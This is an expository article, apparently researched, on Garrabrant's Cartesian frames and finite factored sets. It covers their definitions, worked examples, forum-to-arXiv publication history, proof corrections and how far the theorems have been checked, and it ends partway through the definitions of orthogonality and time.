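# Finite factored sets and Cartesian frames: from forum announcement to arXiv paper

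## What the two frameworks are for, and what counts as checking a theorem

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are two mathematical frameworks by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Cartesian frames describe what an agent can bring about. Finite factored sets describe which variables come before which others in time. Garrabrant presented the first framework in forum posts from October 2020 and the second in a talk whose transcript appeared in May 2021. Papers on both appeared on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, in September 2021. Although the definitions don't depend on AI, Garrabrant said in the talk, which MIRI hosts as *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), that his main motivation was to reduce existential risk, and that he was trying to do so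 by becoming less confused about intelligence, optimization and agency.

The central result is the "fundamental theorem of finite factored sets", which states that a structural relation between variables is equivalent to a statistical one. It isn't entirely straightforward to say whether the theorem is true or who besides its author has checked it, because most of the work appeared outside the channels where mathematicians normally check each other's proofs.

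### Two problems

Formal models of agents usually separate an agent from its environment and have the two exchange observations and actions. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) calls such models "dualistic", in contrast with "embedded" models, where the agent is part of the world it acts in. Real agents are embedded, and the difference can break a theory. For example, AIXI, an idealized agent that makes optimal decisions in any computable environment, would have to compute its whole environment, including itself. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant objects that the usual models take as given both the boundary between agent and environment and one fixed way of dividing the world into variables. A speaker's output, for instance, could be described as mouth movements or as words. A Cartesian frame consists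 of a set of agent options, a set of environment options and a function that maps each pair to a possible world. It still has a boundary, but that boundary is one of many ways to divide up the same worlds. Inputs, outputs and time then have to be derived. The theory does not include utilities or cover what an agent should do.

Finite factored sets are Garrabrant's replacement for a method the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for inferring causal relations, and with them an order in time, from statistics alone or nearly alone. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects that much of the work of inference happens before any statistics are used, when someone gives the reasoner a list of variables. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom is reasoning with the wrong variables, and no amount of data about them will reveal the mistake. Garrabrant instead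 starts with a bare set of possible outcomes and a probability distribution over them, and considers every variable that can be defined on that set. Many of these variables are deterministic functions of one another, and Pearl's method has no tools for that case, at least as the early chapters of his book *Causality* present it and without data from interventions.

### Partitions, independence and causal graphs

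Two tosses of a coin have four possible outcomes: HH, HT, TH and TT. A *partition* of this set is a division of it into nonempty parts that do not overlap and together cover everything. The partition {{HH, HT}, {TH, TT}} separates the outcomes by the first toss, so it can represent the variable "first toss", with each part as one value. Probability textbooks define a random variable as a function from outcomes to values. A partition records which outcomes share a value, but not what the values are. A set of four outcomes has fifteen partitions, including the trivial partition with a single part, and the number grows quickly with the size of the set.

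The *Cartesian product* of several sets is the set of all ways to choose one element from each. The four outcomes above are the product of {H, T} with itself. A factored set is, roughly, a set that someone has chosen to view as such a product.

Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are independent when the probability of any pair of values is the product of the separate probabilities. They are *conditionally independent* given a third variable $Z$ when the same holds once the value of $Z$ is known:

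$$P(x, y \mid z) = P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$$

for all values $x$ and $y$, and every $z$ of positive probability. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20% of the time. Someone draws one at random and tosses it twice.

| Coin drawn | HH | HT | TH | TT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
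| Either | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

In the bottom row, each toss has probability 0.5 of heads, so independence would require 0.25 under HH, but the entry is 0.34. The tosses are dependent because a first head makes coin A, and therefore a second head, more likely. Once the coin is given, however, the tosses are independent. In the row for coin A, dividing the HH entry by 0.50 gives a probability of 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8, and the other entries work out the same way.

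Conditioning can also create dependence. For example, separate tosses of two fair coins are independent, but if a bell rings whenever they match, anyone who hears it can infer one result from the other.

A *directed acyclic graph* records such patterns. It has one node per variable and arrows between nodes, arranged so that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Read causally, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. In the coin examples, arrows run from the coin drawn from the bag to each toss, and from each toss to the bell. A node where two arrows of a path meet head to head, like the bell, is a *collider* on that path. A probability distribution is compatible with the graph if each variable depends only on its direct causes and its own independent chance, so that the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes.

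*d-separation* is a test on the graph that uses no numbers. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) credits it to Verma and Pearl in 1988. Take two variables and a set $C$ of others whose values are known, and look at every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. $C$ blocks a path in either of these cases:

- the path has a node in $C$ that is not a collider on it;
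- the path has a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in $C$.

If $C$ blocks every path between the two variables, it d-separates them. Knowing which coin was drawn blocks the only path between the two tosses of the bent coin. In the bell example, the path is blocked until someone hears the bell.

The classical theorem connects this test with probability, and *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) states its two halves separately. Soundness means that if $C$ d-separates two variables in the graph, they are independent given $C$ in every model on that graph. Completeness means that if $C$ does not d-separate them, they are dependent given $C$ in at least one model on the graph. Together, the two halves make d-separation equivalent to conditional independence in every compatible distribution, which is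 how *Temporal Properties of Conditional Independence in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) states the result.

Completeness allows a particular distribution to contain independences that the graph does not force. For example, if both coins are fair, the first toss taken alone is independent of the bell, despite the arrow between them. This independence disappears if the second coin is slightly biased. Inferring a graph from data therefore requires assuming that there are no such coincidences, an assumption known as *faithfulness*.

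With deterministic variables, faithfulness can fail for every available graph. Suppose a variable $W$ records the results of both of the separate coins. Each toss depends on $W$, whether or not the other toss is known, so a faithful graph must join each toss to $W$ by an arrow. The tosses are independent, so $W$ has to be a collider between them. Knowing $W$ should then make the tosses dependent, but it doesn't, because $W$ fixes both results and two constants are independent. No graph on these three variables fits, however biased the coins are. Garrabrant, Matthias Mayer and colleagues make the general point in *Factored space models* (2024) that where there are deterministic relationships, generally no causal graph meets both the compatibility condition and faithfulness. A variant of the test for graphs with deterministic relations, D-separation with a capital D, has existed since 1990,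 but it requires a graph that has already been drawn.

On a slide for his talk, Garrabrant matched his terms to Pearl's. The finite factored set replaces the graph, conditional orthogonality replaces d-separation, and the fundamental theorem replaces soundness and completeness. The theorem equates conditional orthogonality with conditional independence in every probability distribution that is a product over the factors. It is a familiar type of theorem about a new object, and it is not enough by itself to infer an order in time, though the paper's title may suggest otherwise. *Finite Factored Sets Inferring Time*, a later post in the series, treats the step from orthogonality to time as a further problem and approaches it mostly through examples.

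### How this work gets published

Garrabrant's results appeared on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site with restricted membership. Nobody referees posts on either site. Readers vote and comment, and the author can edit the text at any time. A talk or an introductory post usually comes first, followed by a "sequence", an ordered series of posts that gives the details. The sequence *Cartesian Frames* has twelve posts of mathematics. The proofs for finite factored sets appeared in six posts over the summer of 2021.

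The next stage is an arXiv preprint. Moderators check that submissions are on topic and look like scholarly work, but they do not check proofs. A preprint gives others a fixed, citable text with numbered versions to build on, but the mathematics may be no better tested than it was before posting. Announcing both papers, Garrabrant (2021) described the one on factored sets as approximately identical to the sequence. Two co-authors had rewritten the one on Cartesian frames for philosophers.

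Review by specialists begins only when an author submits a paper to a journal or refereed conference. An editor sends it to people in the field, who recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. Plenty of sound mathematics stays at the preprint stage for years.

### Grades of verification

An *independent check* of a proof is one by somebody who neither wrote the proof nor worked on it with its author. Five kinds of scrutiny matter for these frameworks, and they cannot be neatly ranked because they catch different mistakes.

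Readers' comments are the easiest check to get. A good commenter can find a counterexample in an afternoon, or notice that a step does not follow. When a reader queried a step in a proof, Mayer replied that it was correct but that the reasoning "is not written out properly", and supplied the missing argument, so that one step was checked. But a lack of objections is weak evidence that a proof is correct, because no reader has promised to go through all of it. The transcript of the May 2021 talk drew 97 comments on LessWrong, while the post on polynomials and probability, which proves the fundamental theorem, drew two.

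A rewrite by co-authors tests whether the definitions make sense to someone else, and it tends to expose ambiguities and forgotten assumptions. It is not an independent check, since the co-authors can ask the original author what he meant and may adopt his mistakes along with his notation. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) also contains only a fragment of the framework from the forum posts, so the rewrite is no evidence for the results left out.

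A new proof by other people is probably the best evidence short of a computer check that a theorem is true, particularly if it takes a different route and so is unlikely to contain the same error. However, it may not reveal a fault in the original proof. If the new theorem concerns more general or slightly different objects, someone also has to confirm that the old theorem is a special case of it. The check is weaker than it looks if the original author helped to write the new proof.

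In refereeing, a specialist reads the paper looking for faults. Referees are good at spotting known results under new names, missing hypotheses and arguments that seem wrong. Many do not verify every lemma, and their reports are usually confidential, so an outsider knows that a paper passed but not how closely anyone read it.

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, such as Lean, for a program that accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules. Human readers are less strict. Garrabrant's paper lists eleven identities for use in later proofs and gives "Trivial" as the entire proof of all of them; Lean would require a derivation of each. Early in the same paper, he defines a function whose values are pairs, but a few paragraphs later, in the middle of a proof, he writes it as though its values were single parts. The slip is harmless to a mathematician reading the proof,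 but a proof assistant would reject it.

A proof assistant cannot detect a mistake in translation, where the formal statement is correct but differs from the one the author had in mind. Translation unavoidably involves some choices. According to its notes, *Cardinality of sets*, a Lean version of one section of the textbook *Analysis I*, generally stays faithful to the original text where doing so conflicts with writing idiomatic Lean. A proof assistant also cannot determine whether a relation that a paper names "before" has much to do with time.

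### Dates

LessWrong indexes posts on the subject under the tag *Finite Factored Sets*, and the time stamps there date most of these events.

- October 2020: Garrabrant begins the Cartesian frames sequence.
- 23 May 2021: he posts the transcript of the talk that announces finite factored sets.
- 4 June 2021: the sequence with definitions and proofs begins.
- 24 June 2021: Daniel Filan interviews him for a podcast on AI risk, in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021).
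- 6 and 7 July 2021: Filan posts two worked examples of conditional orthogonality.
- 17 August 2021: Garrabrant posts the proof of the fundamental theorem.
- 31 August 2021: he posts the last two parts, on inferring time and on applications.
- 9 September 2021: a forum member writing as Diffractor posts "Countably Factored Spaces".
- 22 September 2021: Garrabrant submits the Cartesian frames paper to arXiv.
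- 24 September 2021: he announces that both papers are on arXiv.
- 11 December 2022: Magdalena Wache posts an illustrated introduction to finite factored sets.
- 24 July 2023: Mayer posts a reformulation of the framework.
- 2 October 2023: Mayer posts a counterexample for measurable factor spaces, an extension to infinite sets.
- 12 November 2023: Mayer posts a fundamental theorem for those spaces.
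- 3 December 2024: *Factored space models* appears on arXiv.
- December 2024: *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) appears on arXiv.
- 7 July 2025: Mayer announces *A Theory of Structural Independence* on LessWrong.
- 7 November 2025: a member writing as plex posts "Pythia", the newest entry under the tag as of July 2026.

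## Cartesian frames as forum posts, from October 2020

Garrabrant posted *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* on 22 October 2020. The post gave the basic definitions, some worked examples and proofs of the first theorems. It also listed the subjects of eleven more posts, which he published on most weekdays until 11 November. The theory and its proofs, some of which were one word long, were therefore public within three weeks of the announcement.

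He had been developing the ideas for about a year and was posting partly to find collaborators. He also hoped that a fair number of people on the two forums would come to use Cartesian frames as naturally as the usual model of an agent that takes actions and receives observations. He wrote that the perspective mattered more to him than the mathematical structure.

### Frames as matrices

A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds is a triple $C = (A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ is the set of agent options, $E$ is the set of environment options, and $\cdot$ is a function that takes each pair $(a, e)$ to a world $a \cdot e$ in $W$. A world may be a whole history rather than a snapshot, and an option may be a policy that covers years. When both sets of options are finite, the frame is a matrix with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option and a world in each cell.

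In Garrabrant's main example, someone decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | $ur$ | $us$ |
| **no umbrella** | $nr$ | $ns$ |

This will be the "no-forecast" frame. A fact about the world is a subset $S$ of $W$, namely the set of worlds where the fact holds. "I have an umbrella", for instance, is $\{ur, us\}$. Garrabrant defines four things an agent might be able to do with a fact:

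- The agent can *ensure* $S$ if some row lies entirely inside $S$.
- It can *prevent* $S$ if some row lies entirely outside $S$.
- It can *control* $S$ if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can *observe* $S$ if, for any two rows $a_0$ and $a_1$, there is a row $a$ that carries out the policy "if $S$, do $a_0$; otherwise, do $a_1$". In each column, the entry of $a$ must equal that of $a_0$ if it is in $S$, and that of $a_1$ if it is not.

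In the no-forecast frame, the agent can ensure that it has an umbrella, by choosing the top row, or that it has none, by choosing the bottom row. It can also ensure anything that follows from either of these, so it can ensure seven sets of worlds in total, including $W$. It controls just two facts, having an umbrella and not having one. It can neither ensure nor prevent rain, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one. It also can't observe rain, because that would require, among other things, a row that reads $ur, ns$ (umbrella in rain, none in sun), and the matrix has no such row. It observes only the two trivial facts, one always true and the other always false.

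If the agent learns the weather before it decides, the matrix gains two rows. This is the "forecast" frame:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | $ur$ | $us$ |
| **no umbrella** | $nr$ | $ns$ |
| **umbrella only in rain** | $ur$ | $ns$ |
| **umbrella only in sun** | $nr$ | $us$ |

Rain is now observable, since for any two rows there is a row with the rain entry of one and the sun entry of the other. The agent can also now control whether its umbrella matches the weather. Garrabrant points out that nothing in the matrix makes "umbrella" and "no umbrella" the real actions and the two lower rows policies built from them. One could equally treat "match the weather" and "defy the weather" as basic, which would make always carrying an umbrella the complicated policy.

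Some consequences are odder. Suppose a third column represents a meteor that destroys the earth before the agent comes into existence. Every entry in that column is the same world $m$, so every row contains $m$. The agent can ensure only facts that include $m$ and prevent only facts that exclude it, so it controls nothing. It can still ensure that it has an umbrella if there is no meteor. By the definition, it also observes the meteor, because all rows agree in that column and any policy that depends on the meteor is satisfied automatically. For the same reason, a bystander with a single option observes everything. An agent that picks the world itself, in a frame with one column, observes only the trivial facts.

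Garrabrant concedes that this is counterintuitive. He answers that in a theory of choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever the agent can make its choices depend on. This stipulation is reasonable, but it means that theorems about "observables" in this framework are about conditional choice and have little bearing on what an agent sees or knows.

### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

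The main theorem of the introduction is that no fact is both controllable and observable in a frame with at least one column. The proof takes a few lines.

1. Suppose the agent controls $S$. Then some row $a_1$ lies entirely inside $S$ and some row $a_0$ lies entirely outside it.
2. Suppose it also observes $S$. Then there is a row $a$ for the perverse policy "if $S$, do $a_0$; otherwise, do $a_1$".
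3. Take any column $e$. If $a \cdot e$ is in $S$, it must equal $a_0 \cdot e$, which is outside $S$.
4. If $a \cdot e$ is outside $S$, it must equal $a_1 \cdot e$, which is inside $S$.
5. Both cases are impossible, so there is no such row.

In the umbrella example, the policy would be "if I have an umbrella, leave it at home; if I don't, take it". No entry in the matrix could satisfy this policy, so adding rows does not help.

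The same reasoning shows that if the agent can observe $S$, every column must lie wholly inside or wholly outside $S$, so the agent's choice makes no difference to $S$. This gives a quick test for observability, but passing it isn't enough. Rain passes in the no-forecast frame, because one column is all rain and the other all sun, but the agent still lacks the rows needed to respond to rain. Garrabrant also proves a one-sided version, in which an agent with at least one option can both observe and ensure a fact only if every world in the matrix already satisfies it.

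A person can still see that a lamp is off and switch it on, because "the lamp is off at noon" and "the lamp is on at 12:01" are different sets of histories, and the person can observe the first and control the second. Garrabrant took this as a hint that frames contain something like time, with the facts an agent can observe coming before the facts it can control.

### Comparing and combining frames

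Garrabrant said in the introduction that Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, an existing concept in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. He renamed them because he was interpreting them as models of agency, which raises different questions. He could also use the existing operations on Chu spaces, which are closely related to those of linear logic. The later paper for philosophers, *Cartesian Frames*, also uses Chu spaces.

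Take two frames, $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ and $D = (B, F, \star)$. A *morphism* from $C$ to $D$ consists of two functions that run in opposite directions, $g$ from $A$ to $B$ and $h$ from $F$ to $E$, such that

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

for every $a$ in $A$ and $f$ in $F$. It works as an interface that lets the agent of $C$ play against the environment of $D$. There is a morphism from the no-forecast frame to the forecast frame, which sends each row to the row of the same name and leaves the weather alone. There is none in the other direction. In the fourth post of the sequence, Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proved that if a morphism runs from $C$ to $D$, then $D$'s agent can ensure everything that $C$'s agent can. The agent with a forecast can ensure that its umbrella matches the weather, and the agent without one cannot. This is why he reads a morphism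 from $C$ to $D$ as saying that $D$ is at least as strong.

Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if merging identical rows and identical columns makes them the same, apart from the names of the options. For example, if someone owns two umbrellas and the model's worlds don't record which one they carry, the two choices give identical rows, and the second adds nothing. Equivalent frames have the same controllables and observables, and Garrabrant states many of his results only up to this equivalence.

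The *sum* $C \oplus D$ describes an agent that chooses which of two games to play. Its rows are the rows of both frames. Its columns are pairs, one column from each frame, because the environment needs a response to either choice. In the *product* $C \mathbin{\&} D$, the environment chooses the game, and the agent needs a plan for each. Garrabrant's slides, *Cartesian Frames*, give an example in which one frame has only a rain column and another has only a sun column, each with the rows "umbrella" and "no umbrella". Their product is the forecast frame.

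In the fourth post Garrabrant generalizes the example, proving that an agent can observe $S$ exactly when its frame is equivalent to a product of two frames, one whose worlds all lie in $S$ and one whose worlds all lie outside it. He then uses this result to give a second proof that control and observation conflict. If the agent can also ensure $S$, the frame outside $S$ has no columns, because any column would give a world that is both in $S$ and not in $S$. If the agent can prevent $S$ as well, the other frame has no columns either, so the agent has no environment to interact with.

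The *tensor* $C \otimes D$ treats two agents as a team. Each row is a pair $(a, b)$ of the members' options. The columns are less obvious. Each is a pair of functions, $g$ from $A$ to $F$ and $h$ from $B$ to $E$, with

$$a \cdot h(b) = b \star g(a)$$

for all $a$ and $b$. The function $h$ gives the environment that $C$'s agent faces when its partner does $b$, and $g$ does the same for $D$'s agent. The equation requires the two accounts to agree on the resulting world.

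Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a buzzer, and the worlds record only whether it sounds. In Alice's frame, she presses or doesn't, the environment presses or doesn't, and the buzzer sounds if at least one of them presses. Bob's frame is identical. Solving the equation leaves two columns for the team. In one, the buzzer sounds exactly when Alice or Bob presses it. In the other, it sounds whatever they do, because nothing in either frame rules out a third person pressing it. So the team cannot guarantee silence, although Alice and Bob could if nobody else were able to press the buzzer. If the worlds record exactly which of the two pressed, the unwanted column disappears. Garrabrant calls such columns "spurious environments", and the post of 5 November introduces variants of the sum and the tensor that can remove some of them.

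What an agent observes also depends on how finely the worlds are described. If the worlds of the no-forecast frame record the weather but not the umbrella, its two rows become identical. The agent then effectively has one option and, like the bystander, counts as observing the weather, which it could not observe before. The fifth post is about translating frames from one level of description to another.

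Later posts use the operations to define subagents. An *additive* subagent is like a future version of an agent that has committed to some of its options, for example by deciding to eat out but not yet where. A *multiplicative* subagent acts within a larger agent, as a member of a team does. A way to describe subagents was one of the main things Garrabrant wanted from Cartesian frames, because game theory divides the world into separate players and has no natural place for a player who is part of another.

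### The talk, the proofs and the corrections

Garrabrant gave a talk on 25 October, three days after the first post and a day before the post on sums and products. The slides have the same definitions and the same umbrella and meteor examples as the introduction. They contain ten theorems and a lemma, with no proofs beyond a remark that two of the theorems follow from the lemma. They go further than the introduction by including morphisms, sums and products. A list of topics for a second talk includes equivalence, subagents and the tensor, but not time. The slides mistakenly call the frame with one row and no columns "initial", meaning that it has exactly one morphism to every frame. It is actually "terminal", as in the LessWrong list *cartesian frames definitions*, because every frame has exactly one morphism to it.

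Readers therefore had to go to the posts for proofs. The introduction contains ten formal claims, counting lemmas and corollaries. Six have written-out proofs, including the theorem on control and observation, and the other four have only the word "Trivial" as their proof. The fourth post shows in detail that the old and new definitions of observability are equivalent, but five of its proofs are also just "Trivial".

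Most of these claims are easy, but one was false. The fourth post, dated 29 October, originally stated that the facts an agent can control in a sum of two frames are those it can control in at least one of them, as long as neither frame is completely empty. Ramana Kumar replied with a counterexample over two worlds, $x$ and $y$. In one frame the rows are $(y, x)$ and $(x, x)$, so the agent can ensure $x$ but cannot prevent it. In the other they are $(x, y)$ and $(y, y)$, so the agent can prevent $x$ but cannot ensure it. Neither agent can do both, so neither controls anything. In the sum, however, the agent can pick either the row that always gives $x$ or the row that always gives $y$, so it controls $x$.

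Garrabrant deleted the claim and commented, "This is the danger of 'Trivial' proofs." He explained that early versions of the theory dealt only with what an agent can ensure, and that controllables came much later. The post proves the corresponding statement for ensurables. As he said, the mistake seems to have been self-contained, since the theorems on observation don't depend on it.

The longest proofs come in "Eight Definitions of Observability", posted on 10 November. There Garrabrant extends observation from single facts to finite partitions, that is, to variables with finitely many values, and argues that eight definitions of it are equivalent. Two of them concern rows: the agent can observe each value separately, or it has a row for every policy that depends on the variable. The other six are based on three ideas, each in a general version and a version that gives an explicit construction:

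- The frame is equivalent to a product of frames, one for each value, and in each of them that value is certain.
- The frame is equivalent to a tensor, a team with one member for each value, and each member is powerless in worlds where the variable has any other value.
- Giving the agent control of the variable ("internalizing" it) and then handing that control to the environment ("externalizing" it) leads back to an equivalent frame.

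In the umbrella example, internalizing the weather in the forecast frame gives an agent that can choose any of the four worlds. Externalizing the weather then leaves the agent to choose what to do in rain and what to do in sun, which is the forecast frame again. Internalizing the weather in the no-forecast frame produces the same intermediate frame, so externalizing it also gives the forecast frame. Since the round trip doesn't return the original no-forecast frame, the agent in that frame cannot observe the weather.

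The equivalence connects two views of learning. In the product, which Garrabrant calls "updateful", each subagent can ignore the worlds where its observation doesn't occur. In the tensor, which he calls "updateless", each subagent considers all the worlds but affects only some of them. He prefers the tensor because he expects it to cope better with imperfect observation, where a subagent might slightly affect worlds other than the ones it is meant to affect. He argues for this in prose and does not define approximate observation. This omission matters because he had given the prospect of approximate inputs and outputs in the introduction as a reason for deriving inputs and outputs at all.

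The comments on this post contain several substantive corrections. The row-based definitions disagreed when there were no possible worlds, so Garrabrant added the condition that $W$ is nonempty. In one step he had claimed that two frames were isomorphic, but a reader counted their rows and showed that they could not be. He weakened the claim to equivalence, and the reader later proved the version that the argument needs, with help from another researcher, Rohin Shah. The tensor definitions also fail for an agent with no options, so they need an explicit exception.

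The most serious error was in the proof that the product and tensor definitions agree. When listing all the columns of a tensor, Garrabrant treated an environment option as though it were the world that results from it. Merging duplicate columns beforehand fixes this, because two columns that give the same world in every row are then the same column, and the list is complete. The result holds with this change and the exception for empty agents, but the body of the post still contains the faulty step.

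Garrabrant restricted the eight definitions to finite partitions and said that the infinite theory was "probably nice". When a reader who was formalising the results asked whether finite frames would be enough, he replied that he had mostly had finite cases in mind. Under the last post he listed directions for further work, including adding utilities and allowing for probabilistic strategies. He called another, making the theory fit with uncertainty about logical facts, a major open problem.

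### "Time in Cartesian Frames"

The last mathematical post in the sequence *Cartesian Frames* appeared on 11 November. Until then, the theory treated an option as a single choice even if it covered a long period, and an agent had no way to learn anything partway through.

In Garrabrant's example, Yosef and Zoe choose the digits of a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe chooses the second after seeing it, and Yosef then chooses the third. Yosef's frame has eight rows, because he has two choices for the first digit and, for each, four ways to make the third depend on the second. It has four columns, in which Zoe picks 0, picks 1, copies Yosef's first digit or reverses it. The second digit isn't observable in this frame, even though Yosef intuitively sees it before he chooses the third. It fails the column test because it varies with his own choice in the column where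 Zoe copies him.

The solution is to externalize the first digit, treating it as part of the environment. After merging duplicates, the new frame has four columns, one for each combination of the first two digits, and sixteen rows, one for each way of making the third digit depend on them. The second digit is now constant in every column, and Yosef has a row for every policy that depends on it, so he can observe that digit.

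The post represents a point in time as a partition $T$ of the set of complete histories, where two histories are in the same part if they agree up to that point. Later times distinguish more histories, so their partitions are finer. A variable $V$ is *observable in $C$ after time $T$* if the agent can observe it in the frame that results from externalizing $T$. An agent that persists through time becomes a sequence of frames, one for each time in a series of ever finer partitions. Each frame represents the agent from its time onwards.

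Garrabrant proves that along any such sequence the agent's observables can only grow and its controllables can only shrink. Yosef, for example, loses control of the first digit and gains the ability to respond to the second. This result makes precise the hint of time in the first post. But the series of partitions is an input, so someone has to specify which histories agree up to noon before using the theory to work out what the agent controls after noon. The introduction had described deriving time from the structure of a frame.

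In his comments on further work, Garrabrant wrote that much of what he wanted from Cartesian frames had to do with time and that he had only begun to explore this. He suggested considering all pairs of partitions $U$ and $V$ such that some part of the agent could choose $U$ while observing $V$, and asking how fine one can be for a given choice of the other. He thought the resulting frontier looks a lot like time. He did not develop the idea in the sequence, and he did not expect to write more posts on frames for a while. His next framework, finite factored sets, also uses partitions but doesn't require an agent.

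## The May 2021 talk that announced finite factored sets

Garrabrant posted a transcript of the talk on 23 May 2021, and MIRI also hosts it. The first part of the talk is pure combinatorics, the branch of mathematics that counts and arranges finite collections, and the second part applies it to time. He gave the talk again that day to a LessWrong audience, and MIRI's transcript of that session includes the audience's questions and a running text chat. He answered more questions a month later in the AXRP interview.

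The posts on Cartesian frames had left the user of the theory to supply time. In the interview, Garrabrant connected his interest in time with a loop that appears in models of decisions. A Go player imagines what will follow from a move, this influences the move she makes, and her move causes what follows. If the imagined future and the real one are a single variable, the causal arrows form a circle, which Pearl's graphs do not allow. Garrabrant thought such circles came from confusing a variable with a less detailed copy of itself. He wanted a theory where both could exist, each with its own place in time. In the second session he called this "unraveling causal loops" and cited his post "Saving Time" for the idea.

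### Factorizations

A *factorization* $B$ of a set $S$ is a set of nontrivial partitions of $S$, called *factors*. If one part is chosen from each factor, exactly one element of $S$ must lie in all the chosen parts. A *finite factored set* is a pair $F = (S, B)$, where $S$ is a finite set and $B$ is a factorization of $S$.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested in the chat that people picture a set with a coordinate system attached. Each factor is a coordinate, and each combination of coordinates picks out one element, so the size of $S$ is the product of the sizes of the factors. All parts of a factor must be the same size, because fixing one coordinate always leaves the same number of choices for the others.

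The words "exactly one" are essential. A reader asked whether it would be enough for the intersections to cover $S$ together. Garrabrant replied with two partitions of a five-element set, {{0, 1}, {2, 3, 4}} and {{0, 2, 4}, {1, 3}}. Their parts intersect in {0}, {1}, {2, 4} and {3}, which cover the set, but neither partition distinguishes 2 from 4. Because five is prime, the set's only factorization has a single factor with five parts.

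Garrabrant wanted to persuade his listeners that factorizations are as natural as partitions, and he put the two definitions side by side:

| | Partition of $S$ | Factorization of $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Members | nonempty subsets of $S$ | nontrivial partitions of $S$ |
| How they combine | disjoint union | product |
| Condition | the obvious function from the union to $S$ is a bijection | the obvious function from $S$ to the product is a bijection |

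A bijection is a function that pairs off the elements of two sets with none left over. For a partition, the obvious function takes each element of a part to the same element of $S$. For a factorization, it goes the other way, taking each $s$ in $S$ to the list of parts that contain it, one from each factor. So the parts of a partition add up to $S$, and the factors of a factorization multiply to give it. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher in the first audience, remarked that the comparison uses two dualities at once, since it also treats partitions as the counterpart of subsets. Garrabrant agreed that a partition can be viewed either as the dual of a subset or as something built out of subsets, and that the two views behave differently when dualized.

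### Counting factorizations

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations. One has a single factor, which puts every element in a part of its own. The others have two factors with two parts each, and there are just three ways to split the set into two pairs: small and large numbers, even and odd numbers, or inner and outer numbers. Any two of these splits make a factorization:

- {{0}, {1}, {2}, {3}} alone
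- {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} with {{0, 2}, {1, 3}}
- {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} with {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}
- {{0, 2}, {1, 3}} with {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}

For six elements, the factors must have sizes that multiply to six, so there is either one factor with six parts or a factor with two parts and another with three. The first case gives one factorization. For the second, write the six elements into a grid of two rows and three columns, with the rows as the parts of one factor and the columns as the parts of the other. There are $6! = 720$ ways to fill the grid. Reordering the rows or the columns changes the grid but not the factorization, so each factorization comes from $2! \cdot 3! = 12$ grids. The total is

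$$1 + \frac{6!}{2!\,3!} = 1 + 60 = 61.$$

When several factors have the same size, one also divides by the number of ways to swap them. For eight elements, the patterns 2 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 2 contribute 840 each, and adding the single-factor case gives 1,681. These numbers match the table in the talk, which covers sets of up to 25 elements. Sets with a prime number of elements have only one factorization, and so does a set with one element, whose factorization contains no factors. Garrabrant told the second audience he had proved that every number in the table ends in 1, except the 4 for four elements.

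Garrabrant was surprised not to find the sequence in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database where combinatorialists look up whether anyone has studied a sequence before. The Bell numbers, which count partitions, are number 110 of its more than 300,000 entries. The entry for factorizations, A338681, is dated 30 April 2021. When a reader of the transcript asked how he had calculated his table, Garrabrant answered that the entry, which was still a draft awaiting approval, contained some formulas.

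Garrabrant told AXRP that he is not particularly scholarly and finds it hard to work out what others have already done, so he valued the database as an objective test. It is a fairly weak test of novelty, because the sequence's absence suggests that nobody had submitted this count, but coordinates on a finite set are a familiar idea. If factorizations that differ only in the names of the elements count as the same, the sequence becomes the number of ways to write $n$ as a product, which the database already had.

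### History, orthogonality and time

The *history* of a partition $X$, written $h_F(X)$, is the smallest set of factors $H \subseteq B$ that determines $X$, meaning that any two elements that agree on every factor in $H$ are in the same part of $X$.

"Smallest" means that $H$ is contained in every other set of factors that determines $X$. In the chat, Jason Gross asked why there couldn't be two smallest sets, neither containing the other. Garrabrant's answer was that if two sets of factors each determine $X$, so does their intersection. The argument is short:

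1. Suppose $H_1$ and $H_2$ both determine $X$, and let $s$ and $t$ be elements that agree on every factor in $H_1 \cap H_2$.
2. Since $B$ is a factorization, there is an element $u$ that agrees with $s$ on $H_1$ and with $t$ on all other factors.
3. $u$ and $s$ agree on $H_1$, so they are in the same part of $X$.
4. $u$ and $t$ agree on $H_2$. Where a factor in $H_2$ is also in $H_1$, $u$ matches $s$, which matches $t$ there. So $u$ and $t$ are in the same part of $X$ too.
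5. Therefore $s$ and $t$ are in the same part of $X$.

Step 2 is where the factorization does its work, because it allows any combination of coordinates.

The talk defines orthogonality and time in terms of histories. $X$ and $Y$ are *orthogonal* if $h_F(X) \cap h_F(Y) = \emptyset$. $X$ is *weakly before* $Y$ if $h_F(X) \subseteq h_F(Y)$, and *strictly before* $Y$ if the two histories also differ.

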